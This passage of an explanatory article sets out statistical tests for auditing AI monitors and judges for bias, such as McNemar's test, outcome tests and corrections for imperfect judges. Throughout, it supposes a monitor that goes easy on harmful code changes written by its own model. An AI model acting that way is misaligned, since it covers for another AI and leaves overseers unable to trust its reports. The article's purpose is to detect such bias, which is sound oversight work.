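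Drift often has an ordinary cause, such as a software update. If the developer in the example above ran the 5% version for the first 500 changes and the 15% version for the other 500, the expected total would be 100 flags with a standard deviation of 9.4. A monitor with a steady rate of 10% would produce almost exactly the same result. The human testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands also drifted. They blocked three times as many commands early in a session as late in it, which their overall refusal rate doesn't show.

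Drift can also hide a bias between authors. Suppose 15 of a monitor's first 50 flags fall on its own model and 35 on the other, and after an update the split reverses for the next 50. Each half differs significantly from an even split (p = 0.007), but the total is 50–50. An auditor who kept only the year's total would report no sign of bias, though the monitor had been biased all year. Detecting such changes as they happen requires tests designed for change over time.

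### The runs test

The last column of the table comes from the *runs test*, which takes the count as given and checks whether the number of runs is unusually high or low for a random arrangement. Twenty verdicts with ten flags can be arranged in C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways, which are all equally likely if the verdicts are exchangeable.

Only two of these 184,756 arrangements have 20 runs, one that starts with a flag and one that starts without one. The probability of perfect alternation is therefore 2/184,756, or 1 in 92,378. At the other extreme, two arrangements have two runs, with all the flags at one end. A two-sided test counts the arrangements at both extremes, which gives a p-value of 4/184,756, about 0.00002.

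For other numbers, let n₁ be the number of flags, n₀ the number of passes and n their sum. The expected number of runs is

1 + 2n₁n₀ / n

which is 11 for ten flags and ten passes. An even number of runs, 2r, means r runs of flags and r runs of passes. The ways to cut n₁ flags into r runs number C(n₁ − 1, r − 1), and the passes work the same way, so 2 × C(n₁ − 1, r − 1) × C(n₀ − 1, r − 1) arrangements have 2r runs. The factor of two is there because either kind can come first. (Odd numbers of runs have a similar formula.) With ten of each, the result is significant at the 5% level if there are six or fewer runs, or sixteen or more.

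The test does poorly on the drifting row. That monitor raised two flags in its first ten verdicts and eight in its last ten, but its sequence has 10 runs, close to the expected 11. Comparing the two halves directly gives a p-value of 0.023. The number of runs is also only a summary, and a gradual change barely affects it.

The runs test can detect almost nothing when a monitor rarely flags anything, because the number of runs barely varies. A monitor that flags two changes in 500, for example, will nearly always produce five runs. A significant result may also reflect the changes submitted rather than the monitor. If an engineer submits ten harmful changes in one afternoon, an accurate monitor will flag them all in one cluster.

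### When errors cancel

No test on the order of verdicts can detect a monitor that raises the right number of flags on the wrong items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes are harmful. One monitor flags exactly those 100, and another flags 100 harmless changes and misses every harmful one. Both monitors raise 100 flags, and their sequences of verdicts may look equally random.

The reason is simple bookkeeping:

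flags = items that deserve one + false flags − missed items

Even if an auditor knows how many items deserve a flag, comparing that number with the count of flagged items gives only the difference between the number of false flags and the number of missed items. A difference of zero might mean there were no errors, or that there were 100 false flags and 100 missed items.

The same problem affects comparisons between authors. Suppose a monitor reviews changes from its own model and from another model, each of which wrote 50 harmful changes, and it flags 50 changes from each. It may have judged the other model's work perfectly while missing 20 of its own model's harmful changes and flagging 20 of its harmless ones. The equal counts would then hide its leniency toward its own model's harmful changes, which is the leniency that matters most. This could not happen in the example of 40 flags against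 60, because every change was harmless. But biases could still cancel there if the monitor was lenient toward its own model's file deletions and unusually harsh toward its web requests.

A larger sample does not remove this limit, because it comes from the statistic itself. The auditor needs to know the right verdict for at least some items, and must then count false flags and missed items separately for each author. For file deletions and web requests, separate counts for each type of action would be enough, provided someone thought to separate them.

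### Choosing what to count

Coin tossing can have a bias that a count of heads and tails misses. A physical model predicts that a coin flipped by hand will land on the side it started from about 51% of the time, because it wobbles and so spends slightly more time in the air with that side up. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* by having 48 people flip coins 350,757 times. Each person chose the starting side at random for the first flip in a sequence of about 100, then started each later flip with the side the coin had just landed on.

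The coins came up heads 175,421 times, or 50.01%, which is a seventh of a standard deviation above one half and well within chance variation. In the same flips, they landed on the side they had started from 178,079 times, or 50.77%, which is more than nine standard deviations above one half. The bias favours heads when a coin starts on heads and tails when it starts on tails, so it almost disappears from a count of heads. Because nearly every flip started from the previous result, the bias shows up in the order of the results, as slightly fewer changes between heads and tails than unbiased flips would produce.

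In earlier coin-tossing experiments, the statistician Karl Pearson got 12,012 tails in 24,000 flips, and the mathematician John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000. Neither result can settle whether a coin tends to land on the side it started from, mainly because the experimenters did not record the starting side. An auditor who stores only daily totals of flags will have the same problem when someone later proposes a bias that nobody had thought of. Keeping each verdict with its time and item takes little extra effort.

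Counting same-side landings was the right choice, but the total also obscures differences between people and changes over time. Individuals' same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and some people seem to have had no bias. The bias also shrank as people flipped more coins, perhaps because practice made their flips less wobbly. The average of 50.77% may therefore not describe any one person well.

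### Language models' random sequences

Language models asked for random sequences can produce nearly even totals in an order that is plainly not random. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to flip 20 coins, and analysed the answers in overlapping stretches of eight flips. For most models, these stretches contained close to four heads, with less variation than a fair coin would show. In eight fair flips the outcome changes 3.5 times on average, but in most models' sequences it changed about five times, even at high temperature (a setting that increases the randomness in a model's choice of words). At temperature zero, GPT-4 often alternated between heads and tails. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

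A fair coin gives exactly ten heads in twenty flips only 17.6% of the time. One such total is unremarkable, but if a model produced exactly ten heads in sequence after sequence, the lack of variation would be evidence against chance. An auditor who pooled all the sequences into one total would lose that evidence too.

The counts also depend heavily on whether the model makes its choices in one conversation or in separate ones. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked Llama 3 for a single flip in each conversation, it answered heads in all 660 trials at temperatures up to 1. A model can balance a new flip against earlier ones only if they are in the same conversation. Researchers who ask a model to choose at random between activities and tally the choices may therefore get different results depending on the format. These experiments do not show that monitors balance their verdicts in the same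 way, but it seems worth checking when one monitor reviews many items in a single conversation.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that a more even tally can come with a less random order. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, which has only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. When asked for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10, three of the four large instruction-trained versions used the eleven numbers more evenly overall than the base version did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Truly random sequences of this length most often contain three repeats, and so did the base version's sequences. For every instruction-trained version, the most common number of repeats was zero.

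These habits differ enough between models to identify a model by them. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) wanted regulators to be able to check that a deployed model is the one they audited, with the same settings and instructions. They asked models for random sequences of two symbols and calculated 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's test suite for cryptographic random-number generators. From 32 sequences, their classifier picked the right configuration out of 237 in 77% of cases, compared with less than 0.5% for guessing. It was much weaker on new configurations, recognising only 41% of them as new, and only 23% of its reports of a new configuration were correct.

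How much of this depends on order varies with the task. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, and identified which of 51 models had written a sequence with 92.7% accuracy. Their system combines summary statistics, such as how often each number appears, with a component that processes the numbers in order. Removing that component lowered accuracy by only 1.45 percentage points, while removing the summary statistics lowered it by 5.29. The 1.45 points understate what order contributes, because some of the summary statistics also depend on order. With 355 possible values, a tally contains hundreds of separate counts, and the numbers a model picks most often can identify it. A sequence of yes-or-no verdicts has only one count, so everything else that might distinguish one monitor from another is in the order of the verdicts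 or in the items judged.

### How banks check their risk models

Banks have long had separate tests for the number of errors and for their order. A bank's risk model estimates each day's *value at risk*, often defined as a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 trading days, which is about a year.

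The test that Paul Kupiec, an American economist, published in 1995 uses only the count. It compares how probable k exceptions in n days are at the promised rate p and at the observed rate k/n:

LR = 2 ln [ (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n − k) / (p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)) ]

If the model is accurate, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. Four exceptions in 250 days give an LR of 0.77 and a p-value of 0.38, so the test does not reject the model.

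The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, set fixed thresholds for the count in 1996. Up to four exceptions in 250 days put a model in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank usually has to hold more capital, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where regulators presume the model is flawed. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in a year, and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more.

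If the four exceptions fell on four consecutive days, the count would be the same, so Kupiec's test would give the same result and the model would stay in the green zone. But only 247 of the 158,882,750 ways to place four exceptions in 250 days put all four in a row, which is 1 in 643,250. Consecutive exceptions matter to the bank because it may not have time to raise new capital between large losses. They also suggest that the model failed to adjust when markets became turbulent.

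Peter Christoffersen published a test for such clusters in 1998. It compares the rate of exceptions after an ordinary day with the rate after an exception. If the year's four exceptions fall on consecutive days in the middle of the year, the rates are 1 in 245 and 3 in 4. The LR is then 23.5, far above the critical value of 3.84. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of the count and the clustering. An auditor could apply the same calculation to a monitor by comparing its flag rate after a flag with its rate after a pass.

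However, Christoffersen's basic test compares each trading day only with the one before. If the four exceptions fell on a Monday, Wednesday, Friday and the following Tuesday, no two would be on consecutive trading days, so the LR would be 0.13, the same as for four exceptions scattered across the year. Yet four large losses in seven trading days could harm the bank nearly as much as four in a row.

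## What flag rate would an unbiased monitor have?

To judge whether a count shows bias, an auditor needs to know what count to expect from an unbiased monitor. In the example of 40 flags against 60, the expected split was even because the two models had written equal numbers of harmless and otherwise similar changes. In daily use, one model may write riskier code than the other, and even an unbiased monitor would then flag them at different rates. The best way to avoid this problem is to show the monitor two versions of the same item. If that isn't possible, the auditor can plant items whose correct verdict is already settled. An auditor who has only live traffic must estimate the expected count using assumptions that are hard to check.

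### Two versions of one item

Suppose an auditor submits each of 500 code changes to a monitor twice, in separate sessions. One version names the monitor's own model as the author, and the other names another model. Since nothing else differs, both versions should get the same verdict. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct verdict, so the method also works on real changes that nobody has checked.

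| | Other model's name: flag | Other model's name: no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model's name: flag | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Own model's name: no flag | 30 | 430 | 460 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

The totals are again 40 flags against 60. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the *discordant pairs*, those in which the monitor flagged one version but not the other. There are 40 here. The monitor flagged only the version with its own model's name in 10 of them, and only the version with the other name in 30.

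Suppose an unbiased monitor flags a particular change with probability p, whichever name appears. If the two sessions don't affect each other, the monitor flags only the first version with probability p(1 − p) and only the second with probability (1 − p)p. These are equal, so in a discordant pair the flag is equally likely to be on either version. This holds whether p is 90% for an alarming change or 1% for a dull one, so the changes don't have to be similar. McNemar's test is therefore a binomial test that treats each discordant pair as a decision, with a probability of one half.

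A 10–30 split has an exact two-sided p-value of 0.0022. Textbooks often use the normal approximation instead, (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs. Here it equals 10, which gives a p-value of 0.0016. For small samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends mid-p, a variant of the exact test that is less conservative because it includes only half the probability of the observed split. Mid-p gives 0.0015 here.

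The same totals had a p-value of 0.057 when they came from different changes. How much pairing helps depends on how many changes the monitor flags under both names:

| Flagged under both names | Only under own model's name | Only under the other name | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 0.057 |

A change that the monitor flags under both names is alarming in itself, so it provides no evidence about the effect of authorship. McNemar's test excludes such changes, while a test on the totals treats them as random variation. Some discordant pairs, in which the monitor flags the change under only one name, arise just because its verdicts vary from run to run. These pairs split evenly between the names on average, so they make bias harder to detect without causing false findings of bias. The auditor can measure the run-to-run variation by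 repeating an identical prompt.

Pairing works only for features that an auditor can change without changing anything else. Swapping the name shows whether the monitor reacts to the name, but not whether it recognises its own model's coding style. Testing for that would mean rewriting the code in another style, which might also make it clearer or safer.

Crayton (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. The study asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and measured how often they made up facts after different follow-up prompts, some of which applied pressure. But one prompt permitted the models to answer as if the thing existed, so a model that made up facts in response was only following instructions. Crayton concluded that comparisons with this prompt could not measure the effect of pressure, however accurate the scoring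 was.

### Items with a known answer

Engineers had checked all 1,000 changes in the original example, so the auditor knew that none deserved a flag. With planted items like these, an auditor can fill in a full two-by-two table of flagged and unflagged changes for each author. Several tests work on such a table, and they give slightly different results.

Pearson's chi-squared test compares each of the four numbers with its expected value. The monitor flagged 10% of all the changes, so without bias we would expect 50 flags and 450 passes for each author. The test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

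χ² = 10²/50 + 10²/450 + 10²/50 + 10²/450 = 4.44

The p-value is 0.035. Fisher's exact test instead imagines someone dealing the 100 flags at random among the 1,000 changes. The probability that exactly k of them land on the monitor's own model is

P(k) = C(500, k) × C(500, 100 − k) / C(1000, 100)

The probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as 40–60 add up to about 0.045. The simple binomial test, which uses only the flags, gave 0.057.

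| Test | Model of chance | Standard deviation of own model's flags | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 100 tosses of a fair coin | 5.00 | 0.057 |
| Fisher | 100 flags dealt among 1,000 changes | 4.75 | 0.045 |
| Chi-squared | Smooth approximation to the same deal | 4.74 | 0.035 |

The binomial test differs from the other two because it treats each flag as an independent coin toss. The monitor can flag each change only once, so a flag on its own model's work leaves one fewer of that model's changes to flag. This pulls the split slightly towards even, which makes a 40–60 split more surprising than it would be for coin tosses. Fisher's test and the chi-squared test differ because the chi-squared test uses a smooth curve to approximate the distribution of whole-number counts. With the continuity correction, the chi-squared test gives 0.045, the same as Fisher's test.

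When flags are rare, the binomial test and Fisher's test give nearly the same result, because removing a change that already has a flag hardly affects the pool of remaining changes. For a monitor that flags 0.4% of changes, the standard deviations under the two tests differ by about 0.2%.

Fisher's test seems a sensible default for planted items, though it is conservative because it treats the total number of flags as fixed, when the auditor fixed only the number of items from each author. Boschloo's test (1970) treats only the number of items from each author as fixed and never has less power. The gain in power is large with ten items per author and small with 500. As with confidence intervals, the auditor should choose the test before counting flags.

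Harmless changes can't show whether the monitor overlooks harmful ones from its own model, so the auditor also has to plant harmful changes. Suppose the monitor reviews 200 of them under each name and catches 160 under the other model's name and 140 under its own. The chi-squared p-value is 0.021. The auditor should keep these counts separate from those for harmless changes, so that opposite errors in the two sets can't cancel out.

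The harmful changes an engineer plants may be cruder than those a model would write, and the monitor may be more or less alert to artificial items than to real ones. If different people write the items for each author, the two sets may also differ in quality. The auditor can avoid this by writing a single set and assigning the authors' names at random.

### When nobody knows which items are harmful

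In live traffic, the flag rate depends on the author as well as on the monitor. An author's *base rate* is the share of its changes that deserve a flag, and the monitor's *detection rate* is the share of those changes that it flags. The flags on harmful changes and the flags on harmless ones add up to

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate

Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 4% for every author, but its own model writes harmful changes half as often as the other model does.

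| Author | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own model | 5% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| Another model | 10% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 11.6% |

The flag rates are close to the 8% and 12% in the original example, though this monitor has no bias. If the two models write equal numbers of changes, about 40% of its flags will be on its own model's changes. An auditor who tested this 40–60 split against an even split would be using the wrong expected count, and more data would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

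Differing base rates can also hide a bias. Suppose the monitor's own model has a base rate of 10% and the other model 5%, and the monitor catches 80% of the other model's harmful changes but only 40% of its own model's. The flag rates are then 7.6% for its own model and 7.8% for the other, so an auditor who compared them would see no sign of the bias.

### How often the flags prove right

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) call a comparison of decision rates between groups a *benchmark test*. Researchers usually try to adjust for relevant differences between the groups, such as loan applicants' credit scores, but they can adjust only for recorded differences.

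The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test* to get around this problem. It compares how often the decisions prove right. If 80% of the flags on one author's changes are justified but only 50% of those on another's, the monitor seems to be flagging the second author on weaker evidence. The auditor needs to investigate only the flagged changes, which is far less work than checking them all.

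The outcome test gives the wrong result for the unbiased monitor in the table above. The monitor's flags are right 51% of the time for its own model (4.0 out of 7.8) and 69% of the time for the other (8.0 out of 11.6). An auditor would wrongly conclude from this that the monitor is too harsh on its own model, whereas the flag rates wrongly suggested that it was too lenient.

The outcome test can mislead because a double standard concerns borderline cases, while the test averages over all flagged cases. Suppose the monitor flags any change that is at least 50% likely to be harmful. If its own model's flagged changes are all about 55% likely to be harmful, about 55% of those flags will be correct. If half of the other model's flagged changes are 55% likely to be harmful and half are 95% likely, 75% of those flags will be correct, even though the monitor applied the same threshold to both models.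 Economists call this problem *infra-marginality* because the average includes cases far from the margin. In Gaebler and Goel's illustration, a bank lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, and 71% of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64% in the other.

Gaebler and Goel's remedy is to require both tests to agree. Their *robust outcome test* indicates bias against an author only if the monitor flags that author's changes more often and those flags are correct less often. The unbiased monitor above flags the other model's changes more often, but those flags are also correct more often, so the test is correctly inconclusive.

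They prove that this works under one main condition. Let R be the probability that a change is harmful, given all the information available to the monitor. The condition, known as the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that among changes with a given R, the share written by author B either keeps rising or keeps falling as R rises. The monitor flags author A's changes when R is at least t_A, and B's when R is at least t_B. Under the condition, if B's changes are flagged at a higher rate than A's but B's flagged changes turn out to be harmful less often, then t_B is lower than t_A, so the monitor flags B on weaker evidence.

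Gaebler and Goel (2024) give a short proof in a preprint of the same paper. They first assume the opposite, that t_B is at least as high as t_A.

- If B has the lower base rate, the condition ensures that no larger a share of B's changes than of A's lies above any given threshold. Raising B's threshold can only reduce B's share, so B can't have the higher flag rate.
- If B has the higher base rate, the condition ensures that B's changes above any given threshold are at least as likely to be harmful as A's. Raising B's threshold can only increase that likelihood, so B's flags can't prove right less often.

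Either way, one of the two observations is impossible, so one of the two tests always indicates the right direction. The auditor doesn't know which test that is, but if both indicate the same direction, that direction is right.

The condition can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other, and this seems a real danger when a monitor reviews its own model. Suppose both models have a base rate of 5% and the monitor flags anything at least 20% likely to be harmful. It understands its own model's code perfectly, so it flags exactly the harmful 5%. Of the other model's changes, 10% look equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and the monitor flags them all. The other model then has twice as many flags, and only half of them prove right. The robust test would indicate a double standard, although the threshold was 20% for both. (The other model does get false flags that the monitor's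 own model avoids, and some people would call that bias too. But its cause is ignorance, and lowering or raising a threshold would be the wrong cure.)

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and found that it held approximately in all four. In simulations based on these data, when the robust test gave a result, it almost always correctly identified which group faced discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often suggested discrimination against the group that the decision makers had favoured. They also examined 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people and found contraband less often. The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, suggested discrimination against white people in about a third of the agencies, which would contradict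 a large body of earlier research.

The robust test does not measure the size of a bias. It often misses small and moderate biases when base rates differ greatly, because the group with the higher base rate tends to have both a higher flag rate and a larger share of correct flags. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence of fairness.

### When the totals point the wrong way

An auditor can sometimes explain a difference between authors using a recorded feature, such as the type of change. Suppose that in the original example of 1,000 harmless changes, the monitor's own model had written mostly text edits and the other model mostly file deletions.

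| Type of change | Own model: flags / changes | Other model: flags / changes |
|---|---|---|
| File deletions | 24 / 100 (24%) | 59 / 400 (15%) |
| Text edits | 16 / 400 (4%) | 1 / 100 (1%) |
| All changes | 40 / 500 (8%) | 60 / 500 (12%) |

Within each type of change, the monitor flagged its own model at a higher rate, even though the totals, again 40 and 60, suggest leniency towards that model. This reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. It happens here because the monitor flags deletions more often, whichever model wrote them, and the other model wrote four times as many deletions.

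The *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test* compares changes of the same type. For each type, it calculates how many flags would fall on the monitor's own model if authorship made no difference. That model wrote 100 of the 500 deletions, so we would expect it to receive a fifth of the 83 flags on deletions, or 16.6. It wrote four fifths of the text edits, so we would expect it to receive 13.6 of their 17 flags. The expected total is 30.2, and the observed total is 40.

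The test also needs the variance within each type, which comes from the same dealing of flags that Fisher's test uses:

variance = (own changes × other changes × flags × passes) / (N² × (N − 1))

where N is the number of changes of that type. The two variances add up to 13.7, and (40 − 30.2)² / 13.7 is 7.0, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.008. The auditor would now report that the monitor is harsher on its own model, the opposite of what the totals suggested.

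McNemar's test is the extreme case of this method, in which each pair of versions forms its own type and the formula reduces to (b − c)² / (b + c). We can therefore think of pairing as controlling for every feature of an item, including those that nobody recorded.

With ordinary categories, the auditor must choose what to control for, and can control for too much. Gaebler and Goel give the example of police officers who search people on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An analyst who compares people only within neighbourhoods will find no discrimination. Similarly, if a developer tells a monitor to be suspicious of a commenting style that only a rival's model uses, comparing only changes with the same style will hide the resulting bias. The auditor therefore needs to justify each feature that the comparison holds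 constant. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test also adds up results across types of change, so opposite biases on different types can cancel.

### Correcting the counts of an imperfect judge

If the auditor knew each author's base rate, the flag-rate equation would give the expected number of flags. People rarely have time to check thousands of live changes to estimate that rate, but they could check a few hundred and have an AI judge check the rest. The auditor must then correct for the judge's errors.

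The flag-rate equation applies to the judge as well, and solving it for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and estimates the two error rates from a small set of human-labelled items. For example, if a judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 4%, and it flags 7.8% of an author's changes, the formula gives a base rate of 5%.

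The correction works badly when the denominator is small or there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether AI recommenders suggest items that exist in a catalogue, had only three labelled examples of items missing from the catalogue for one film dataset. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero.

Using one set of estimated error rates for every group is a less obvious risk, because the rates may differ between groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of reviewers made similar points about a scientific paper. The calibration set contained no pairs of two human reviewers, so the analysis assumed that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs as for the others, an assumption the paper describes as plausible but untested.

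*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, on biology questions, the difference between a judge's detection rate and false-flag rate was 0.38 when it marked one model's answers and only 0.09 when it marked another's. Using the same calibration for two models could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

A bias audit needs separate labels for each author, because using the same error rates for both makes the estimates inaccurate and assumes away the bias the auditor is trying to find. Suppose the auditor's judge, like the monitor in the earlier example, catches 40% of its own model's harmful changes and 80% of the other's. Applying the 80% to both authors turns a flag rate of 7.6% into an estimated base rate of 4.7%, when the true one is 10%. The auditor would conclude that the two models were about equally safe.

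*Prediction-powered inference*, which researchers introduced in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating the two error rates separately:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge calls 12% of one author's 5,000 changes harmful, and people check a random 200 of them. The judge had called 10 harmless changes harmful and missed 2 harmful ones, so the average difference is (2 − 10)/200, or −4 percentage points. The corrected rate is 8%, with a 95% margin of about 3.5 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of labels. If people found 18 harmful changes among the 200, the human labels alone would have given 9%, with a margin of about 4 points. The judge's 5,000 verdicts therefore improve the estimate only slightly. (A refinement that gives the judge's verdicts less weight does somewhat better.)

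### Why high agreement is not enough

Arawjo's simulations suggest that researchers should apply the correction even when the judge agrees well with people on a sample, though many skip it in that case. When there was no real difference between two groups, ordinary tests on raw judge scores often found one. For yes-or-no verdicts from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), the tests gave false alarms about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally describe as almost perfect. Corrected tests kept the false-alarm rate close to 5%, as long as the human-labelled items were a random sample.

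A judge that is right about most items can still make its few errors mostly in one group's favour, and with enough items even a small imbalance becomes statistically significant. A judge that agrees closely with people also makes few of the random errors that would otherwise partly hide the imbalance.

Arawjo also found the problem in 860 real essays, written on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters gave the topics nearly equal scores (p = 0.47). The average score from six AI judges differed between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges overrated essays on one topic. Correcting the scores using 30 human-rated essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. Across 300 random selections of those essays, the corrected test was significant 5% of the time.

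Crayton's study shows the same problem in a comparison of prompts. The automatic scorer had a pooled F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives found, and its maximum is also 1). But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% after one prompt to 33.3% after another, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. On 300 matched questions per prompt, one kind of pressure increased made-up answers by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer. A more careful rater put the increase at 2.3 points, which was not significant. That rater was itself a language model, so neither figure can be treated as ground truth.

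A correction protects against false alarms, but its estimate is still imprecise if there are too few labels. For another pair of prompts, Crayton used 48 labels per prompt to correct a difference of 11.3 points. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per group, which may be enough for a valid test, but an auditor who wants to rule out a bias of a few points will need many more.

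### Testing a limit with a noisy judge

An auditor may also want to show that a harmful share is below some limit, for example that fewer than 5% of a model's changes are harmful. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the flag-rate equation to convert such a limit into a limit on the judge's flag rate. If a judge flags 80% of harmful changes and 4% of harmless ones, a harmful share of 5% corresponds to a flag rate of 7.8%. The observed flag rate must be below 7.8% by a margin that covers the random variation in the judge's verdicts and the uncertainty about its two error rates.

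If the judge gives 10,000 verdicts and the auditor knows its error rates exactly, the flag rate would have to be below about 7.4% for a test at the 5% level. If the auditor instead estimates the error rates from 1,000 labels, 50 of them for harmful changes, the flag rate would have to be below about 6.6%. Most of the extra margin comes from uncertainty about the false-flag rate, because nearly all changes are harmless and a small error in that rate affects all of them. The method's guarantee is approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable with very few labels or very rare failures.

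Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. This example doesn't meet it if 3% of the changes are harmful. The auditor would have more power testing the 1,000 human labels directly, without the judge, because the method uses those labels only to estimate the judge's errors. When harm is rare, as it usually is for monitors, a judge needs a very low false-flag rate to be useful. Prediction-powered inference makes fuller use of the labels, and it had more power than Feng and colleagues' method in most of their experiments.

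### When the labels are biased

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the labels carries over into the certificate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that people are an unreliable standard because annotators disagree with one another and have their own biases, such as deference to apparent authority.

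Labels can also be biased towards the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the judge's verdict on the form where they entered their labels, and acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the verdict. In the earlier example, the judge made 12 errors in 200 items. If the people labelling those items had seen its verdicts and accepted half of its errors of each kind, the correction would have been −2 points instead of −4. The estimate would have been worse, at 10% instead of 8%, but its margin would have shrunk from 3.5 points to about 2.5, because the labels would have disagreed with the judge less often.

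The most serious case is when the labellers share the monitor's bias. If they also trust the monitor's own model too readily, they will label some of that model's harmful changes as harmless. The monitor's failures to flag those changes will then look like correct decisions, and its detection rate will seem equal for both authors. More labels with the same bias would not help. The outcome test has the same weakness, because someone has to decide whether each flag was right.

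Hiding the author's name and the monitor's verdict from the labellers removes the most obvious sources of bias. Where possible, the auditor can also replace the labellers' opinions with a direct test, such as running the code in an isolated environment to see whether it deletes the files. The auditor can check the labellers for bias the same way as the monitor, by planting harmful changes under both models' names among the items they label and counting how many they catch under each.

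## What have such tests found in AI judges and monitors?

Researchers have found some bias in almost every AI judge and monitor they tested. The sizes of these biases are harder to compare because the studies count different things. If a judge changes a tenth of its verdicts when someone adds an irrelevant detail, it may be badly biased, or most of those changes may be random variation, because it changes nearly as many when someone repeats the same question.

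### The same paper from two universities

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine language models review 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which had accepted half of them. The researchers changed the author and institution at the top of each paper but kept the text the same. They used eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and ETH Zurich, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Gondar, each with a male and a female name. Each paper therefore had 16 versions with a strong affiliation and 16 with a weak one. Pairing every strong version with every weak one gave 256 comparisons per paper, and the version rated higher on a scale from 1 to 10 won each comparison.

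For each model, the researchers ran a two-sided binomial test against one half. One model, apparently Llama 3.1 70B, preferred the strong affiliation in 90.5% of papers, with a Wilson interval from 71.1% to 97.3% and a p-value of 0.00022. These figures fit 19 wins out of 21. If neither affiliation had an advantage, the probability of 19 or more wins would be

(C(21, 19) + C(21, 20) + C(21, 21)) / 2^21 = (210 + 21 + 1) / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.00011

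and doubling this gives 0.00022.

The test therefore seems to have used only 21 of the 252 papers. The other 231 were presumably ties, which the researchers dropped. Dropping ties is reasonable, just as McNemar's test ignores pairs with the same verdict, but it means that the 90.5% is a share of only the papers on which affiliation made a difference. The strong affiliation won 7.5% of all papers.

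Another model, apparently Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, had a similar win rate of 92.9%, but its interval and p-value fit 210 wins out of 226. Affiliation made a difference to more than ten times as many papers for this model as for the other, which can't be seen from the win rates alone.

Reducing 256 comparisons to one result per paper also seems to make the preference look more consistent than it is, probably because even a narrow majority within a paper counts as a whole win. Over all the comparisons, Llama 3.1 70B rated the strong affiliation higher in about 2.9% and the weak one higher in 1.0%, so the strong affiliation won about 74% of the comparisons in which the ratings differed.

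Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated "soft" ratings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating before it picks one, and the soft rating is the average weighted by those probabilities, to two decimal places. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B rated the strong affiliation higher in 4.3% of comparisons by ordinary ratings and in 68.6% by soft ones. The figure for the weak affiliation also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%. The finer scale broke most of the ties, but the strong affiliation's share of comparisons with a winner was about the same, at 74% by ordinary ratings and 72% by soft ones. The researchers nonetheless interpret the strong affiliation's increase as a much stronger bias that training had hidden from the final answers.

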